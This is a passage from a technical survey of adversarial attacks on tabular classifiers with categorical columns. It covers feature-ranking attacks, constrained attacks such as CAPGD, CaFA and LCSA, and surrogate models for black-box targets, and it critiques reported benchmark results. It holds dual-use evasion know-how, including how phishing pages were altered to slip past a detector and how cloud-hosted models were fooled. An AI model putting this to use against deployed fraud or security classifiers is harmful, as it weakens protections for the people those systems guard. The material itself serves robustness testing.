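Orsini and colleagues extend the guarantee to any smooth classifier, meaning one whose output curves by a limited amount. This covers many more models, but the guarantee weakens as γ gets smaller. For non-concave classifiers, Wang and colleagues' lower bound on γ shrinks to zero as the gradient does.

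### Two changes that only work together

Suppose the lender's model gives extra credit only to applicants who have a permanent contract and want to buy a car. Let P be 1 for a permanent contract, K be 1 for a car loan and N be 1 for a nurse, with each being 0 otherwise. The log-odds of repayment for applicant C are

−0.3 + 0.1 · N + 1.5 · max(0, P + K − 1).

C is a driver with a fixed-term contract who wants to consolidate debts, so all three start at 0.

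| Change | Log-odds | Probability of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3 | 0.43 |
| Permanent contract | −0.3 | 0.43 |
| Purpose to car | −0.3 | 0.43 |
| Occupation to nurse | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| Permanent contract and purpose to car | 1.2 | 0.77 |

With k = 2, greedy search first changes the occupation to nurse and then finds no second swap that helps. It stops at 0.45, and the model still predicts default. The pair that would flip the prediction has a submodularity ratio of 0, because each change alone adds nothing.

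FSGS fails too, since re-examining subsets can only drop earlier changes. The gradient doesn't help either, because P + K − 1 is −1 at C's row, so the last term is flat and the swap scores for contract and purpose are both zero. An attacker can find the pair by trying all pairs, which takes 15,390 rows in the 20-column table. PCAA's random draws can also find it.

FSGS succeeded with single changes on the logs and patient records, so those tests give almost no evidence about interactions. The comparison by Xu and colleagues is more informative, because full search beat greedy search by about 9 or 10 points in several tests with more than one change. These gaps don't include any loss from choosing the wrong columns, because both searches had already selected their columns.

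### Integrated gradients and IGSG

Averaging the gradient along a path can reveal effects that the gradient at the original row misses. Integrated gradients do this along a straight line from a baseline row x′ to the row x. The score of input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dt,

which is the change in the input times the average slope along the line. The scores of all inputs add up to f(x) − f(x′), the actual difference between the two outputs. To get the score of a categorical column, add the scores of its one-hot entries.

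In the loan example, take C's row as the baseline and the row with both changes as x. Along the line, P and K rise together from 0 to 1. The slope for each is 0 on the first half and 1.5 on the second, so each gets a score of 0.75. The two scores add up to the full rise of 1.5 in the log-odds. However, the attacker had to know where to end the line, because a line to a row with only one of the changes would give both columns a score of zero.

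*Robusta* (2021) offers some evidence that these scores identify the inputs an attack depends on. In a test on adversarial images of handwritten digits, undoing the changes to the 40 pixels with the highest scores corrected the prediction for about 90% of the images, compared with about 50% for 40 random pixels. The 50% figure is high for such a small part of the image, which suggests that many of the attacks had only barely succeeded.

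Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Attack-free Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Robustness on Categorical Data*, use integrated gradients to evaluate robustness without running an attack. Their metric, integrated gradient–smoothed gradient (IGSG), measures how sensitive the classifier is to each column and accounts for the classifier's decision boundary. They use the metric as a penalty in training so that the model depends less on sensitive columns.

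Models trained this way were more accurate under attack than those trained with the best earlier methods, by about 0.4% to 12.2% on average, and the advantage was clearest on datasets with many dimensions. This supports the idea that sensitivity to individual columns makes a model vulnerable. It is weaker evidence that models rely on only a few columns, because reducing sensitivity to every column could have the same effect.

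### Rankings fixed for the whole dataset

Gradients and integrated gradients give each row its own ranking of columns. An attacker can also rank the columns once and use the same ranking for every row. The simplest way is to rank them by their correlation with the label. A categorical column with more than two options has no single correlation, so the attacker has to compute one for each one-hot entry or use a measure such as information gain, which is how much knowing the column's value reduces uncertainty about the label.

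Such a ranking needs no access to the model, but it can be wrong for a particular row. Contract type may be the most important column overall, but an applicant who already has the most favourable contract gains nothing by changing it. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the model uses the column.

A SHAP value measures how much a column contributes to the model's prediction for a single row, averaging the column's effect over the possible combinations of the other columns. Averaging the absolute values over many rows ranks the columns for the whole dataset. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) uses SHAP values to choose which column to change next, and columns with larger values are more likely to be picked. It reports success rates above 90% for an attack that sees only the target's predicted labels.

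For a categorical column, the attack prefers options whose SHAP values are close in absolute size to the current option's, ignoring the sign. An option that adds 0.5 to the prediction therefore counts as close to one that subtracts 0.5, although swapping them shifts the prediction by 1. Computing SHAP values can also take many model evaluations, which a tester should include when counting an attack's queries.

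Gressel, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance Guided Attack*, tested fixed rankings in more detail. Their attack, FIGA, ranks the columns and compares the average row of each class to decide whether to raise or lower each column. For a phishing site, it moves the top n columns towards the average legitimate site. The total change is ε times the sum of the row's scaled values, divided equally among the n columns. (The printed formula for the direction has the wrong sign and would move the row away from the other class.)

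FIGA is poorly suited to categorical features. It treats every one-hot entry as a separate yes/no column and rounds changes back towards the original value, so an entry that rises from 0 to 0.9 returns to 0. It also does not ensure that each categorical feature ends up with exactly one category selected.

Gressel and colleagues ran FIGA on 52 features of phishing and legitimate websites. For each model, they tried up to 13,000 combinations of ranking method, n and ε, and the table gives the best result. They allowed any change to the features, even if no real website could have the resulting values.

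| Model | Success | Columns changed | ε | Best ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 100% | 6 | 0.25 | information gain |
| MLP | 100% | 7 | 0.57 | information gain |
| FastAI tabular network | 100% | 49 | 0.49 | information gain |
| Decision tree | 98.7% | 25 | 4.0 | permutation importance |
| XGBoost | 99.5% | 20 | 4.0 | recursive elimination |
| Random forest | 96.2% | 21 | 4.0 | recursive elimination |

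Permutation importance measures how much accuracy drops after shuffling a column, and recursive elimination repeatedly removes the least useful column. Changing a single column could be enough to fool the three non-tree models, and all the ranking methods worked about equally well against them. This suggests that the size of the change mattered more than the choice of columns. The trees were much harder to fool, and attacks on them worked best at the largest ε in the search, which allows a total change of up to four times the sum of the row's scaled values.

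Ballet and colleagues advised the opposite, changing only the less important columns. Gressel and colleagues disagree, but the two groups have different aims. Ballet and colleagues wanted changes that people would be unlikely to notice, while a phishing site only has to look right in the browser and can hide changes in its code.

### Which columns proved most susceptible

Gressel and colleagues are unusual in naming their top features. The most important feature of the websites was the number of links, followed by the number of times "www" appears, the number of directories in the address, the number of digits in the page's code and the amount of JavaScript. The only clearly categorical feature in the top ten was the address's protocol, which ranked eighth. These features best separate the two classes, but they aren't necessarily the ones an attacker can best exploit.

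Wang and colleagues measured each attribute's sensitivity by changing one attribute at a time, then searched for a single set of attributes that worked for attacking many rows. The most sensitive attributes tended to be the ones the attack chose most often, although Wang and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for this. A fixed ranking can therefore be a reasonable starting point if it is based on the model's responses.

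There is less reason to expect a ranking to carry over from one model to another. In the phishing test, increasing the number of changed columns from 22 to 26 made FIGA more successful against the decision tree but less successful against the random forest, although both are tree models trained on the same data. The best ranking method also differed between models. Even retraining the same network can change the effects of individual swaps, as it did in the RNA study by Valencia and Hendrix.

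## Keeping the altered row valid

A row can have exactly one category in every categorical column and still be impossible. If an attack raises applicant C's loan amount above the lender's maximum, no real application could contain that value. In TabularBench, Simonetto and colleagues found that ignoring such rules makes models look more robust than they are and leads to worse choices of model and defence. This is probably because an attack that ignores the rules produces many invalid rows, which the benchmark counts as correctly classified.

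### Four kinds of constraint

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) divides a table's rules into four kinds. The examples below use some invented rules for the loan table.

| Constraint | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immutability | the attacker can't change the column | the lender confirms each occupation with the employer, so C remains a driver |
| Boundaries | the value stays within a range | loans run from 1,000 to 40,000 |
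| Type | the value is a real number, a whole number or a category | purpose is exactly one of the three options |
| Relationship | two or more columns fit together | a loan can't exceed one year's income |

Immutability, boundaries and types each concern a single column, so PGD can enforce them by leaving the column unchanged, clipping it or rounding it. Relationships are harder to enforce because a change in one column can require a change in another. In the URL dataset, for example, a hostname can't be longer than the address that contains it. Some rules also depend on the original row, such as the CTU rule that an attacker can add network connections but can't remove any. Simonetto and colleagues list 14 relationships for URL, 10 for LCLD, 30 for WIDS and 360 constraints for CTU.

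### CPGD: penalties in the loss

CPGD (constrained PGD) gives each rule a penalty that is zero when the row obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation. The attack then takes PGD steps along the gradient of

L(x, y) − (sum of the penalties).

The penalty for the rule that a loan can't exceed a year's income could be max(0, loan − income). If the attack has raised C's loan to 32,000 while income is still 30,000, the penalty is 2,000, and its gradient pushes the loan down and the income up. Measured in dollars, this penalty would far outweigh a classification loss of about 0.5, so a tester has to put the two on a similar scale.

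Penalties work less well for categories, because a penalty meant to keep the category valid also makes it harder to change. Suppose the penalty on a one-hot entry is its distance from the nearest allowed value, 0 or 1. As the entry for "car" rises from 0, the penalty pushes it back toward 0 until it passes 0.5.

### CAPGD: repair and adaptive steps

CAPGD (constrained adaptive PGD) keeps the penalties and adds a repair after each step. The repair recomputes every column that a rule defines by a formula. Suppose the loan table also has a column for the loan divided by income. If a step raises C's income from 30,000 to 40,000, the repair changes this ratio from 0.67 to 0.50.

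The step size starts at 2ε, enough to cross the whole allowed region. At set checkpoints, CAPGD halves it if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, unless it already halved it at that last checkpoint. The attack runs twice, once from the original row and once from a random point within the budget.

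CAPGD also uses momentum, which carries part of the previous move into the next one:

xₖ₊₁ = R( Π( xₖ + 0.75 (z − xₖ) + 0.25 (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) ) ),

where z is the point that an ordinary projected gradient step would reach, Π is the projection onto the budget and R is the repair. (The formula in the paper's main text has xₖ₊₁ on both sides. The algorithm in its appendix has the version above.) Because the repair comes last, it can push the row back over the budget. TabularBench's *Attacks*, the documentation for the code, lists a margin for ε, which may be there to leave room for this.

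Simonetto and colleagues tested the attacks on five networks with an L2 budget of 0.5. They attacked only rows from the class that matters most in each dataset, such as phishing addresses or loans the lender wrote off. The table gives some of the robust accuracies, in percent, including results for MOEVA and CAA, two attacks that use search.

| Dataset | Model | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
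|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | TabTransformer | 93.6 | 91.9 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 |
| URL | STG | 93.3 | 93.3 | 72.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 |
| LCLD | TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 |
| LCLD | RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| WIDS | TabNet | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 |
| CTU | VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 40.8 |
| CTU | TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

CPGD barely affected any model. A likely reason is its fixed step-size schedule, which starts at a tenth of the budget and, with the ten steps used here, makes each step a tenth as long as the one before. If the code scales each gradient to length 1, as L2 attacks usually do, all ten steps together cover only 11% of the budget. The same problem made PGD weaker than FGSM in the tests by Rajhans and Khawarey.

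Two other results support this explanation. CAPGD without its adaptive step size still lowered TabTransformer's robust accuracy on URL to 34.6%. *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same figure, 34.7%, for ordinary PGD with 20 steps of 0.1, which is more than enough to cover the budget of 0.5.

### Which parts of CAPGD mattered

Simonetto and colleagues also removed parts of CAPGD one at a time. The table shows TabNet's robust accuracy in percent, so a higher number means the removed part was more important to the attack.

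| Version | URL | LCLD | WIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CAPGD | 19.3 | 6.3 | 10.2 |
| No repair after each step | 19.2 | 30.4 | 10.1 |
| No start from the original row | 27.6 | 33.1 | 20.7 |
| No random start | 29.7 | 10.8 | 17.5 |
| No adaptive step size | 34.4 | 7.3 | 42.3 |

The adaptive step size mattered most on URL and WIDS. The repair helped only on LCLD, where seven of the ten relationships are nonlinear. Removing either starting point also weakened the attack, though perhaps partly because the attack then gets one attempt per row instead of two. Simonetto and colleagues didn't test CAPGD without momentum, so momentum's contribution is unknown.

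### MOEVA, CAA and the CTU result

No gradient attack changed any prediction on CTU, but this doesn't mean that the models are robust, because MOEVA, a genetic algorithm that uses no gradients, fooled TabNet on every row. MOEVA keeps a population of altered rows, combines and mutates them, and selects those that do best on misclassification, distance and constraint violations together. In these tests it ran for 100 generations of 100 new rows, so it tried about 10,000 altered rows for each original.

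With 1,000 generations, MOEVA also brought RLN and VIME down to zero on CTU. Valid adversarial rows therefore existed for those three models, but CAPGD failed to find them. TabTransformer and STG withstood even the longer search, which is better evidence of robustness, though a different attack might still succeed.

CAA (constrained adaptive attack) runs CAPGD first and uses MOEVA only on the rows that CAPGD couldn't flip. Each attack succeeded on rows where the other failed, 477 for CAPGD and 953 for MOEVA, so the combination is stronger than either alone. It is also faster than MOEVA alone when CAPGD flips most of the rows. Against TabTransformer on the URL dataset, CAA took 17 seconds and MOEVA took 75.

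### CaFA: rules mined from the data

Writing hundreds of rules by hand takes time and knowledge of the field. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a database tool to find rules in the training data. These rules are denial constraints, which list conditions that can't all hold for a pair of rows.

One such rule is that no applicant in the loan table has both a higher income and a larger loan than another. If an attack raised C's income to 60,000 and left the loan at 20,000, C would have a higher income and a larger loan than B, which would break the rule. But with only three applicants, the pattern is probably a coincidence, and a mining tool can't determine whether it reflects how the lender works.

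Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore measured the completeness and soundness of the mined rules. Completeness is the share of genuine test rows that satisfy all the rules. To measure soundness, they took rows that satisfied the rules, broke one of four known relationships in each, and counted how often the rules detected the violation. On a bank marketing dataset, their chosen set of 5,000 rules had 88.3% completeness and 75.1% soundness. A set of 3.5 million rules detected every violation but also rejected 85.6% of the genuine rows.

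### How TabPGD handles mixed columns

CaFA first runs an attack called TabPGD, which works as follows.

1. Start from a random valid row within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient and move each numerical column by a fixed fraction of its range, in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Round whole-number columns.
4. For each categorical column, add the new gradient entries to a running total and switch to the option with the largest total.
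5. Clip the numerical columns to their ranges and to the budget.
6. Stop if the model is wrong. Otherwise repeat from line 2, for up to 100 steps.

Ben-Tov and colleagues set the budget, the most a value can change, to 1/30 of its column's range, and the step size to 1/100 of the budget. If incomes run from 20,000 to 120,000, an income can change by at most 3,333, in steps of about 33.

Whole-number columns are more of a problem. If a column's range is below 30, a change of 1 exceeds the budget, so the column can't change. In a column with a range of 300, a step is only 0.1, and rounding to the nearest whole number would undo it every time. The pseudocode rounds up instead, which would favour increases over decreases.

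The categories have no such limit. In the earlier example with contract type and purpose, TabPGD would change C's contract to permanent and the purpose to car in the first step. Choosing the largest gradient entry is safe here because TabPGD compares options only within one column, where the option with the largest entry also has the highest swap score. Adding up the gradients over several steps also makes the choice depend less on any single row.

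TabPGD can change many columns at once, so an optional extension runs it repeatedly and freezes the least useful column after each run. The extension scores each column by multiplying its gradient by its scaled change. For a swapped category, this is the same as the swap score, but computed with the gradient from the altered row.

Finally, a logic solver looks for values that make the row satisfy every mined rule. It lets up to half of the columns vary, starting with those that the fewest rules restrict. A binary search keeps the number of freed columns small so that the row is more likely to still fool the model.

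### CaFA's results

The feasible success rate is the share of test rows that fool the model and satisfy the mined rules. The table gives the rates for an MLP.

| Attack | Phishing | Bank | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.3% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| PGD, then the solver | 2.3% | 14.1% | 8.5% |
| CPGD | 3.4% | 10.9% | 25.4% |
| MOEVA | 43.5% | 8.8% | 20.5% |
| CaFA | 67.0% | 28.4% | 32.5% |
| CaFA with column freezing | 58.5% | 27.3% | 32.4% |

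CaFA did best on all three datasets. Freezing columns lowered the success rate only slightly on Bank and Adult and reduced the average number of changed columns, for example from 5.1 to 3.2 on Adult. On the phishing data, the model misclassified 99.8% of the rows altered by TabPGD alone, but only 19.4% of those rows satisfied the rules. After the solver projected the rows, the model misclassified 78.5% of them, and 88.5% satisfied the rules.

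The low success rates for the other attacks need careful interpretation. Ben-Tov and colleagues gave PGD and CPGD a budget of 100, which hardly limits most columns, so it isn't surprising that the altered rows broke the rules. As printed, the success rate also includes rows that the model misclassified before any attack. These made up 11.0% of the bank data, so an attack that changed nothing could score about 10%. MOEVA's 8.8% on that data may include very few real successes.

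The choice of rules matters at least as much as the choice of attack. Ben-Tov and colleagues also mined rules with an older method, Valiant's algorithm, which had only 7.9% soundness on the bank data. Under those rules, CaFA with column freezing succeeded on 87.8% of the bank rows instead of 27.3%. A feasible success rate means little without a measure of the rules' quality.

They also tried to turn the altered rows into real web pages, using 11 phishing sites that their detector had caught. About 55% of the modified pages then evaded the detector. For this dataset, the 5,000 mined rules were no better at keeping rows realistic than changing as few columns as possible, because the mining tool had missed subtle relationships between the shares of different kinds of link.

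### LCSA: passing changes on to dependent columns

CAPGD's repair handles columns that follow an exact formula. LCSA (likelihood-constrained structural attack), by Zhou and colleagues, extends the idea to looser relationships that it learns from the data. It trains ten models on different samples of the rows. Each model learns which columns depend on which others and uses a small network to predict each column from its parents, the columns it depends on. These dependencies can't form a loop, so the attack can always update a column's parents before the column itself.

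In the loan table, every applicant's loan equals 27,500 − 0.25 × income. Suppose LCSA has learned that the loan depends on income in this way. If the attack raises C's income by 8,000, LCSA also lowers the loan by 2,000. In general, the change in column j is

δⱼ = νⱼ + average of [ fⱼ(altered parents) − fⱼ(original parents) ],

where νⱼ is the change that the attack chooses directly, fⱼ is a model's prediction for the column, and the average is over the ten models.

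This also changes the gradient. Suppose, in scaled units, that the loss rises by 0.1 per unit of income and falls by 0.6 per unit of loan, and that one unit of income lowers the loan by 0.5. The total slope along income is then 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. Zhou and colleagues argue that this helps the attack when a column's own gradient is close to zero. The attack could already reach the same rows by choosing income and loan separately, but the changed gradient can give it a better route to them.

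The learned links are statistical, so they may not match what an attacker can do. An applicant who overstates income, for instance, doesn't have to ask for a smaller loan.

LCSA handles categorical features with averaged embeddings and projection onto the simplex, and picks the most probable category at the end. It scores a row by how badly the ten models predict its columns, and limits how much the attack can raise this score. In the main tests, the limit was the median score of the training rows, so a typical row could double its score. LCSA ignores the limit for the first four of 20 steps, then adds a penalty whose weight grows for as long as the row exceeds the limit. On URL, 98.5% of the altered rows met the limit, compared with 71.2% when the weight was fixed.

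### How well LCSA works

The table gives robust accuracy in percent under the same L2 budget of 0.5.

| Dataset | Model | No attack | PGD | CaFA | CAPGD | LCSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | TabTransformer | 93.6 | 34.7 | 17.2 | 11.3 | 2.1 |
| URL | STG | 93.3 | 80.1 | 74.5 | 73.1 | 14.8 |
| LCLD | TabTransformer | 69.5 | 45.8 | 33.7 | 27.9 | 5.1 |
| LCLD | STG | 66.4 | 63.1 | 57.8 | 56.4 | 46.3 |
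| WIDS | STG | 77.6 | 76.8 | 72.1 | 61.9 | 67.6 |
| CTU | VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 14.5 |

Zhou and colleagues report that LCSA did best in 45 of 50 settings, 25 with an L2 budget and 25 with an L-infinity budget. Four of the 45 are ties on CTU in which no attack had any effect, but LCSA was still clearly the strongest attack overall.

The L-infinity results show that even the best attacks miss many altered rows that would fool the model. Any row within 0.5 in L2 distance is also within 0.5 in L-infinity distance, so a perfect attack would lower accuracy at least as much with the L-infinity budget. Yet when the budget changed from L2 to L-infinity, VIME's robust accuracy on LCLD rose from 2.9% to 15.7% under LCSA, and TabNet's rose from 7.1% to 28.5% under CAPGD.

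To test whether the altered rows looked unusual, Zhou and colleagues trained an isolation forest on normal data. This detector splits the data at random and flags rows that take few splits to separate from the rest. On URL, it flagged 19.4% of LCSA's successful rows, compared with 70.2% for PGD, 61.4% for CAPGD and 32.7% for CaFA. On CTU, it flagged 52.9% of LCSA's. The results don't include the rate for unaltered rows, so some of the 19.4% may be false alarms. An isolation forest also splits on one column at a time, so it is better at finding extreme values than broken relationships between columns.

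LCSA did less well on a check against the datasets' own rules. Its rows broke at least one rule in 4.1% of cases on URL, 22.6% on LCLD and 51.5% on CTU. The other attacks broke rules more often, but Zhou and colleagues measured their rates before any final repair. If rule-breaking rows counted as failures, LCSA's average robust accuracy on LCLD would be at least 15%, but the reported figure was about 12%. The reported accuracies therefore seem to rely on the learned score alone, and some of LCSA's successes are probably invalid rows. This matters most on CTU, where LCSA's advantage is largest.

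Removing the links between columns while keeping the averaged embeddings raised average robust accuracy from 10.3% to 23.3% on URL and from 58.0% to 93.1% on CTU. On LCLD, replacing the averaged embeddings with Gumbel-softmax samples raised robust accuracy from 11.7% to between 18.1% and 21.3%, depending on the temperature.

### Does the budget let categories change?

CAPGD and LCSA both use an L2 budget of 0.5. This may rule out categorical changes altogether, because moving a one-hot feature from one category even to a tie with another takes an L2 distance of 0.71. Simonetto and colleagues chose L2 because they consider it suitable for both numerical and categorical features.

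CAA applies a single budget, ε, to the whole row, and its success test rejects any altered row farther than ε from the original. LCLD's categories are one-hot encoded, so if those entries run from 0 to 1, none of the successes on LCLD at a budget of 0.5 can include a changed category. TabularBench's documentation lists a single norm and a single ε, with no separate allowance for categories. However, it doesn't explain how the distance treats categories, and a distance based on integer codes would allow some swaps.

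Simonetto and colleagues also ran CAA on LCLD with other budgets. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

| Model | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 23.8 | 7.9 | 2.2 | 7.1 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 17.0 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| STG | 66.4 | 59.5 | 53.6 | 38.5 | 48.9 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

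With one-hot distances, only the budget of 5 allows category swaps, up to 12 per row. RLN and TabNet already fail almost completely at 0.25, so changing numerical columns is enough to fool them. The attack did worse at 5 than at 1 on four of the five models, in some cases only slightly, even though every row allowed at 1 is also allowed at 5. CAPGD's first step at a budget of 5 is 10 units long, which may be too coarse. These results are therefore little help in judging how the models respond to changed categories.

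LCSA's definition of the budget also covers the whole row, but the algorithm seems to apply it only to numerical columns. The projection shrinks numerical changes to fit the budget, but for categories it only enforces the simplex constraint. The final check, after rounding, tests the prediction and the learned score but not the distance. As described, LCSA can therefore swap any category as long as the learned score stays acceptable.

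This could give LCSA an unfair advantage over CAPGD, but it probably doesn't explain most of the difference. LCSA's lead is larger on URL, whose features are mostly counts and lengths, than on LCLD. Its results at smaller budgets also suggest that changes to numerical columns cause most of the drop in accuracy. On LCLD, with the same limit on the learned score, average robust accuracy was about 68% without an attack, 50.1% at a budget of 0.1 and 11.5% at 0.5. If categories can be swapped equally freely at both budgets, swaps and small numerical changes together account for less than a third of the drop at 0.5. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many categories changed.

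CaFA's budget explicitly covers only numerical columns, so its results give the clearest sign of what happens when an attack can change categories freely. On the phishing data, TabPGD with column freezing but without the solver changed an average of 2.07 columns in the rows that were both successful and feasible. The largest numerical change in those rows averaged only 0.05% of the column's range, so most of the changed columns were probably categorical. Against TabNet on Adult, the same attack changed 1.35 columns on average, with a largest numerical change of 0.1%.

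## Building a surrogate for a model whose gradients are hidden

PGD, CAPGD and the swap score all need the gradient of the model under attack, which is unavailable for many tabular models. Tree ensembles such as XGBoost have no useful gradient, so CAPGD can't run on them, as Djilani and colleagues note. Other models may be neural networks behind an interface that returns only a label or a probability.

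When a model's gradients are hidden, a common approach is to attack a surrogate. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) ran FGSM and PGD on a convolutional neural network, then gave the altered rows to a random forest, one of its targets.

A tester who owns the model can also query it as often as necessary. In *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) compared query attacks with surrogate attacks on four kinds of tree ensemble. HopSkipJump and a similar query attack fooled the targets 98–100% of the time on two public datasets, more often than any surrogate attack did. But they query the target many times for each row, while a surrogate attack submits each altered row once. A surrogate attack therefore measures what someone with very little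 access could do, and may greatly understate the worst attack the model could face.

### The procedure

1. Collect rows with the same columns as the target's input.
2. Label them, either with known outcomes or with the target's own outputs.
3. Train a differentiable model on the labelled rows. This is the surrogate.
4. Attack the surrogate, using swaps or mixtures for the categorical columns.
5. Decode the altered row into ordinary column values. Check that it is valid and that the surrogate still gets it wrong.
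6. Submit the decoded row to the target.

The check on the surrogate in step 5 helps explain failures. If the surrogate classifies the decoded row correctly, rounding or repair has undone the attack. If the surrogate misclassifies it but the target doesn't, the attack worked on the surrogate but didn't transfer.

Itzhakev and colleagues kept only rows that both the surrogate and the target got right, so that the target's existing mistakes wouldn't count as successful attacks. This removed 31% of the test rows in their intensive-care dataset.

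### Why the row has to be decoded

The surrogate and the target may use different numbers for the same category. Suppose the surrogate codes occupations alphabetically, so that nurse is 3, while the lender's model codes them by frequency, so that engineer is 3. The attack changes applicant C's occupation from driver to nurse. If the attacker submits the surrogate's code, 3, the lender's model treats C as an engineer. The attacker has to submit the word "nurse" and let the lender's software encode it.

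Scaled numbers cause the same problem. If the attacker's data have a mean income of 50,000 and a standard deviation of 20,000, a scaled income of −0.5 means 40,000. If the lender's data have a mean of 60,000 and a standard deviation of 25,000, −0.5 means 47,500 in the lender's model. The attacker should submit 40,000, which the lender's software will scale to −0.8.

When the target is a tree ensemble, it often encodes categories differently from the surrogate. In *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal*, Mathov and colleagues coded categories as integers for their surrogate but not for LightGBM, which handles categories and missing values itself. A mixture such as 60% driver and 40% nurse has no meaning for a model like this, so an attack that uses mixtures has to round each one to a single category before the transfer.

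### Similar data, labels or probabilities

An attacker without query access can train the surrogate on similar labeled data. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) tested this on images of handwritten 8s and 9s in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*. They trained the targets on 5,900 images and the surrogates on 5,900 different ones with their original labels. Surrogates trained on a fifth of those 5,900 images produced attacks that transferred about as well.

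Itzhakev and colleagues also trained the surrogate on separate data from the same source. Mathov and colleagues made the stronger assumption that the attacker has the target's own training data.

If the attacker can query the target for labels, a few unlabelled rows may be enough to start with. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, began with 100 images of handwritten digits and used the target's labels to train a first surrogate. They then made new images from the old ones with the formula

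x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ f_c(x)),

where c is the label the target gave to x, f_c is the surrogate's output for that label, and λ is a step size, here 0.1. The target labels the new images, the attacker trains a new surrogate on the larger set, and the process repeats. Each round doubles the set, so three rounds turn 100 images into 800.

Papernot and colleagues made two changes to this method. They reversed the sign of λ every three rounds. A positive step moves an image deeper into its current class and a negative one moves it towards the boundary, so alternating may help the surrogate learn both regions. They also limited later rounds to 400 new images each, chosen at random. Over ten rounds, this limit reduces the number of queries from 102,400 to 3,600.

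The table gives the share of test images on which a neural-network surrogate and its target chose the same label.

| Target | Basic method | Alternating steps | Alternating steps, fewer queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 78.0% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Logistic regression | 82.2% | 89.2% | 83.3% |
| Support vector machine | 79.7% | 83.8% | 77.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 81.8% | 85.7% | 82.5% |
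| Decision tree | 62.8% | 61.1% | 48.6% |

Attacks may transfer even when the surrogate agrees poorly with its target. The decision tree was the hardest target to imitate, but in a separate test, with every model trained on the full training set, it misclassified 87.4% of the images altered to fool a logistic regression.

Papernot and colleagues also used Amazon's and Google's machine-learning services to train digit classifiers, then attacked them through surrogates. With a logistic regression surrogate built from 800 queries, they produced adversarial examples that Amazon's model misclassified 96.2% of the time and Google's 88.9%. Amazon's model was also a logistic regression, which probably made it an easy target. The attack could also change each pixel by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers didn't test how many errors random changes of that size would cause.

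All of these experiments used images. On tabular data, the formula for generating new data would add fractions to one-hot entries, as FGSM does, and the target can't label such a row. A tester could instead swap in a different category, chosen by its swap score, and query the target with that row.

Output probabilities give more information per query than labels do. For applicant C, the label is "default", but the probability of 0.574 also shows that the case is close. The surrogate can learn to match such probabilities by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

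KL = Σ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ),

where pₖ is the target's probability for class k and qₖ is the surrogate's. It is zero when the two agree. If the surrogate gave C a 0.9 probability of default, the divergence would be 0.36, and training would pull the surrogate back towards 0.574. With only the label to learn from, training would push it towards 1. The advantage shrinks when the target is nearly certain about every row, because its probabilities are then almost the same as labels.

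### A surrogate for mixed columns

Mathov and colleagues built their surrogate for tables with numerical and categorical columns. It has two parts, which they trained one after the other. An embedding network turns the whole row into a short vector of 4 to 20 numbers, and a single-layer classifier predicts the outcome from that vector. (Elsewhere, an embedding stands for one category. Here it stands for a row.)

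The embedding network was trained with a triplet loss, which pulls each row's vector towards the least similar row of the same class in the batch and pushes it away from the most similar row of another class. Rows of the same class end up close together even if their columns have very different scales.

The attack then looks for a row that fools the surrogate while its vector stays close to the original's:

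1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input row.
2. Select the changeable column with the largest gradient entry that the attack hasn't selected yet.
3. Use an optimiser to update all the columns selected so far.
4. Move each updated column to the nearest value it may take.
5. Stop if the surrogate is wrong. Otherwise repeat.

(As printed, step 2 picks the largest entry and not the largest in absolute size, so it would overlook a column that the attack ought to lower.)

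The embedding only partly solves the problem with integer codes, because the gradient in step 1 still follows their meaningless order. Step 4 guarantees that each value is possible by itself, but it doesn't check combinations of values across columns.

Mathov and colleagues attacked 500 rows from each of three datasets and tested the altered rows on a LightGBM model, a random forest and a single decision tree. For the Airbnb listings, where the models predict the logarithm of the price, an attack succeeded if the prediction was off by more than 0.75. The figures in brackets are for a version of the attack that selects columns by their importance to the target.

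| Dataset | Surrogate fooled | LightGBM | Random forest | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home loans | 98.2% | 38.3% (44.3%) | 35.9% (42.2%) | 38.2% (47.5%) |
| Intensive care | 94.4% | 27.0% (36.3%) | 20.4% (36.3%) | 23.6% (60.5%) |
| Airbnb listings | 99.8% | 14.4% (29.8%) | 18.8% (32.9%) | 21.4% (31.5%) |

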